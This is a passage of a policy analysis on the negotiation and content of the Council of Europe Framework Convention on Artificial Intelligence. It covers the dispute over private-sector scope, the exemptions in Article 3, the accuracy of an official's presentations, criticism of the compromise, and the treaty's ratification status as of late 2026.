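The slides put the number of non-state observers at 68, but just over fifty names appear under that heading, and The Future Society appears twice. The list is probably incomplete, since it omits Digitale Gesellschaft, a Swiss organisation that the CAI had admitted in January 2023. Hernández Ramos gives a total of 64. Both totals count the organisations entitled to attend, whether or not they came. Neither is comparable with the figure of 129 representatives in the CAHAI, which includes governments.

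Twenty-four of the names on the slides were companies and associations in a partnership that Penninckx's department ran. The Secretary General had started it on 8 November 2017 by exchanging letters with eight technology firms and six associations, according to the Council of Europe's *Assessing challenges*. Digital Watch's *Council of Europe expands cooperation with internet companies* describes one of the partnership's aims as giving companies "a seat at the table with governments" when shaping internet policy.

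The partnership made it easier for companies to enter the CAI. In the terms of reference, ministers admitted all the partners as observers. They also kept 21 organisations that had been observers to the CAHAI, but newcomers such as Fair Trials had to apply and present themselves at a closed hearing.

Companies had no more right than civil society groups to join the drafting group, but they had less need to. Hoxtell found that business representatives said little once they realised that the treaty would set general principles and place no new direct duties on them. Their attendance fell considerably after the CAI published its working draft in July 2023. Civil society groups wanted more than most governments were willing to accept, so exclusion from the drafting group mattered more to them.

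## Settling the scope and adopting the treaty, 2024

The draft that the Council of Europe (2023) published on 18 December still contained three versions of the article on scope. Option A applied the convention to any AI system that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, whoever ran it. Option B applied it directly to public authorities and required states only to take "appropriate steps" regarding private companies. Option C covered both sectors in principle but let states address the risks from companies "progressively".

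### The deadlock over private companies

The CAI failed to settle whether the treaty would cover private companies at its plenary of 23–26 January 2024. The United States wanted a treaty for public bodies that governments could extend to their companies by opting in. The EU preferred to cover companies from the start and let governments opt out. The law firm Akin Gump reported in *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* that the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to private companies.

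A government could have kept its companies outside the treaty under either system, so the dispute was about the default. With an opt-out, a government that did nothing would have been bound in full, and one that wanted to exempt its companies would have had to announce it.

The text was also getting shorter. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations*, which summarises a Euractiv report, lists the protection of health and the environment among the provisions removed by then. The adopted treaty omits the December draft's article on this. It also omits an article on protecting whistle-blowers, which was in square brackets in that draft because delegations had not agreed on it.

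Schneider told delegates at the opening of the tenth plenary on 11 March that the text was almost finalised, according to the Council of Europe's *10th Plenary Meeting* (2024). But the main question was still open. The European Commission and the American delegation did most of the bargaining over it, and delegates discussed the contentious points in a late-evening plenary, according to CADE's *Landmark agreement reached on Council of Europe’s AI treaty*.

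Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, an Icelandic member of parliament, had followed the negotiations for the Parliamentary Assembly and attended several plenaries. Ævarsdóttir (2024), in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, recounts that the version sent out before the meeting included new opt-out clauses, one of them with strict conditions. The drafting group, closed to her and all other observers, then produced a different solution at the end, which left the plenary no time to analyse or debate it properly. Observers, who had been able to comment on most of the treaty, had almost no chance to comment on the compromise that mattered most to them.

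The CAI adopted the text unanimously on 14 March and sent it to the ministers the next day. The Assembly received it on 20 March, debated it under its urgent procedure and gave its opinion on 18 April, also unanimously. Ævarsdóttir's draft opinion contained eleven amendments, none of which appears in the final text. The ministers adopted the convention on 17 May 2024, five years to the day after their Helsinki decision.

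The treaty opened for signature on 5 September at a conference of justice ministers in Vilnius. Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, the United Kingdom, Israel, the United States and the EU signed that day, according to Agence Europe's *European Union among first signatories of Council of Europe’s Framework Convention*.

### What Article 3 requires

Article 3 of the treaty requires each party to apply the convention to AI activities by public authorities and by private actors working on their behalf (Council of Europe, 2024). According to the explanatory report published with the treaty, these private actors include companies under contract to a public body (Council of Europe, 2024). A government therefore cannot escape its duties by hiring a firm to run its benefits system, for example.

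For all other private activity, each party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. It must declare which of two methods it will use when it signs or ratifies. It can apply the treaty's principles and its duties on remedies, risk and oversight (Chapters II to VI) to companies, or it can take "other appropriate measures". According to the explanatory report, these measures may be administrative or voluntary and need not include new legislation. A party may change its declaration at any time.

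The same bargain included a reporting duty. Within two years of joining, and periodically after that, each party must tell the Conference of the Parties, the treaty's follow-up body, how it has addressed both the public and the private sector.

A separate exemption allows parties not to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, "with the understanding that" these activities respect international law and democratic institutions. Most of the December options had covered only "essential" security interests and exempted activities only "if" they met such standards. The final wording drops "essential" and replaces what looked like a condition with an understanding, which gives governments more room. The explanatory report narrows the exemption somewhat. The treaty still covers ordinary police work when national security is not at stake, and civilian uses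 of systems that also have security uses.

The treaty excludes national defence altogether, using wording from the Council of Europe's Statute. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A laboratory experiment on a new recruitment model would normally be exempt, but a trial on real job applicants probably would not.

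### Penninckx's two slide decks

Penninckx described the convention to outside audiences before and after this bargain, in his slides of December 2023 and his slides for the technology companies' workshop in May 2024. The table compares the two sets of slides.

| Subject | December 2023 | May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of an AI system | None | The OECD's definition |
| Scope | Not covered | Public and private sectors, with limited exemptions |
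| Records | Duty to record and store how systems are used, with access for affected people | Duty to document the system and its use, with enough information for people to contest decisions |
| Remedies | Accessible and effective remedies for human rights violations | An effective possibility of complaining to an authority |
| Risk assessment | Duty to give providers and users effective guidance | Duty on "relevant AI actors" to carry out assessments |
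| Bans | Possible, by decision of national authorities | Possible |

The May slides reproduce the definition of an AI system in Article 2 of the treaty, which follows the wording the OECD adopted on 8 November 2023. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that may influence physical or virtual environments. Penninckx described using the OECD's wording as a way to stop different definitions from multiplying around the world. The December draft already contained this wording, so he could have included it then.

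Someone who read either deck would expect a general right to see the records, but the treaty provides less. The December draft required states to give information to affected people only "where appropriate and applicable", and the Council of Europe kept that phrase in the treaty. The final article also covers only systems that could "significantly affect" human rights, and each state decides which systems those are.

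The negotiations helped individuals on the complaint procedure. The whole clause was in square brackets in December, but it was kept, and Penninckx reported it correctly. The broader duty to provide remedies, however, applies only "to the extent remedies are required" by a state's existing international obligations. Penninckx had made a similar point in general terms in his December slides, where he described the safeguards as "not in fact new rights" but ways of keeping existing ones usable when people know far less about a system than those who run it.

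Neither deck mentions human review, which the CAHAI had wanted as a normal right in the public sector. The December draft still recognised its importance, but the treaty does not. The Council of Europe's explanatory report gives human review, before or after a decision, as an example of an effective safeguard, but the report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty.

Penninckx's account of risk assessment is the least accurate part of the May slides. He told the companies that the treaty obliged "relevant AI actors" to assess the effects of their systems. Article 16 puts the duty on states, which must "adopt or maintain measures" for identifying and reducing risks. A state may make developers assess each system, but it may also sort types of system into risk categories itself. Penninckx also listed an obligation to apply "sufficient" preventive measures. That word was in the December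 draft and is still in the explanatory report, but the treaty requires only measures that "seek to ensure" that states adequately address harm. Companies in the audience could have wrongly concluded that the convention regulated them directly.

On bans, the slides are close to the treaty's text, which was weaker than the December draft. That draft would have required states to set up mechanisms for a ban or moratorium on uses incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The treaty only requires them to "assess the need" for a ban or moratorium, and each state decides what is incompatible. Penninckx called this a "possibility" in both decks. Governments can ban harmful products without a treaty, so the convention adds only the duty to consider doing so, which he left out. His term "red lines" suggests something firmer.

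### Does it apply to the private sector?

Penninckx wrote in May, "The CoE Framework Convention applies to both public and private sectors." This is true in the sense that each party has a binding duty to address the risks private companies create, to declare how it will do so and to report on the results.

The slide leaves out the choice in Article 3. Its wording would also have described Option A, which would have given companies' and ministries' systems the same status. Under the adopted text, the detailed duties apply to ordinary companies only where a government says so. Penninckx did mention "limited exemptions" for national security and research, as well as the exclusion of defence, so a reader would reasonably assume that nothing comparable applied to the private sector.

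According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Norway declared on signing that it would apply Chapters II to VI to private actors. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" instead. If a company in Norway used Amazon's recruitment system, Penninckx's example from 2021, the treaty's full set of duties would apply once Norway had ratified it. In Ukraine, the outcome would depend on which measures the government considered appropriate.

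This had been the most disputed point in the negotiations and the one with the greatest practical effect for an audience of companies. Slides have little room for qualifications, though, and Penninckx may have explained the choice aloud.

### The critics and the case for flexibility

The Assembly welcomed the treaty but called the unequal treatment of companies "a significant loophole". It pointed out that private entities develop and use many AI systems, and that the European Convention on Human Rights already requires states to protect people from abuses by private actors. It asked all Council of Europe members to choose, when they ratify the treaty, to apply it fully to companies.

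The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's privacy watchdog, had objected before the last plenary, although it had representatives in the EU's delegation. In a statement that Ævarsdóttir quotes, the EDPS (2024) warned that such general and "largely declarative" provisions would lead countries to apply the treaty differently. It also criticised the lack of red lines, or even of clear criteria for drawing them. The final text confirms both concerns, because it leaves each government to judge which effects are significant and which uses are incompatible with human rights.

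Kleijssen, Penninckx's former superior, also criticised the draft. In comments that Ævarsdóttir reproduces, he wrote that it fell short of the expectations raised by the CAHAI's final report, and that he had pushed for a stronger text on companies and national security. He put his hopes in the Conference of the Parties, because similar committees had helped turn the organisation's data protection and cybercrime conventions into global benchmarks.

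Defenders of the compromise usually argue that a stricter treaty would have had fewer members. Hernández Ramos's point about differing legal traditions supports this view. The Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe’s draft AI Treaty* also links the outcome to the need to keep Canada, Japan and the United States on board, while noting that states can now "pick and choose". Given the threats made in January, the risk of losing members was a real constraint.

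Ævarsdóttir accepted much of this. She thought flexible wording would help countries with different legal systems to ratify, and she did not propose reopening the deal on companies. But she would have settled for an opt-out with conditions, which would have covered companies by default and let a minority of states exempt theirs. Civil society groups had similarly argued in a letter to US Secretary of State Antony Blinken that if a provision conflicted with American law, the United States could take an exception for itself without asking every other country to give up the safeguard.

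This argument is better because the need for American participation explains why the United States had to be able to opt out, but not why Ukraine or any other European state needed the same choice. Nobody can know whether the United States would have signed a treaty that required it to ask publicly for an exemption.

Ævarsdóttir was less willing to compromise on national security. The European Convention on Human Rights and Convention 108+ both apply to security work and allow limited restrictions, so she saw no reason to leave such work out of the AI treaty. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) also objects to a "blanket exemption", but misquotes the treaty as exempting the protection of "national interests", a much broader category than national security interests. In Council of Europe states, people can still rely on the existing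 human rights treaties to challenge a surveillance system. But they lose the benefit of the new convention's specific duties, such as documenting the system and assessing its risks, which could help them find out that it exists.

### The treaty and the EU's AI Act

Penninckx told the companies in May that the treaty and the AI Act were "complementary instruments". He said the Act replaces national legislation in EU countries with directly applicable EU law, while the convention deals with cooperation between governments on AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

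This is a fair description of their legal form, though the Act had little national AI legislation to replace. But it understates how closely the two are connected inside the EU. Under Article 27 of the treaty, EU countries apply EU rules in their dealings with one another, provided they respect the treaty's object and purpose. The European Commission (2025) proposed declaring that the EU would apply Chapters II to VI to companies through the AI Act and other EU law, and the EU made such a declaration when it ratified the treaty. The Act is therefore the main way of carrying out the treaty for companies in the EU.

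### Where the treaty stands

The European Parliament gave its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 at the ministers' session in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). On 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database still listed this as the only ratification among 21 signatories.

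The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and takes effect a little over three months later. Even if four more governments had ratified the day after that count, it could not have taken effect before February 2027, so it was not in force in December 2026.

The EU's ratification does not count towards the three required from Council of Europe members, because the EU is not a member. None of its 27 countries has signed separately. Unless some of them do, the three ratifications will have to come from the 15 Council of Europe members outside the EU that have signed, including the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Norway and Ukraine. Albania was the latest of these to sign, on 15 June 2026.

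The treaty's flexibility has brought in some of the countries it was meant to attract. Of the 11 non-member states that took part in the negotiations, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay have signed, while Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru have not. European governments accepted the weaker clause on companies largely to secure American participation. The United States signed on the first day, under the Biden administration, but has so far neither ratified the treaty nor made a declaration about private companies.

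The delay also postpones the safeguards that the Assembly and Kleijssen were counting on. The reporting duty begins only when a state becomes a party, and the Conference of the Parties cannot start work until the treaty is in force. Until then, governments cannot use the treaty's procedures to question another country's approach to its companies.

Some of the supporting work has gone ahead without ratifications. Penninckx described HUDERIA, the non-binding method for assessing risks, as a task of the CAI's secretariat in his December slides and as work of the CAI in his May slides. The committee adopted the method in November 2024. Governments and companies can use it now, but the treaty does not require them to choose it over another. The new committee on digital technologies, the CDNET, has since replaced the CAI.
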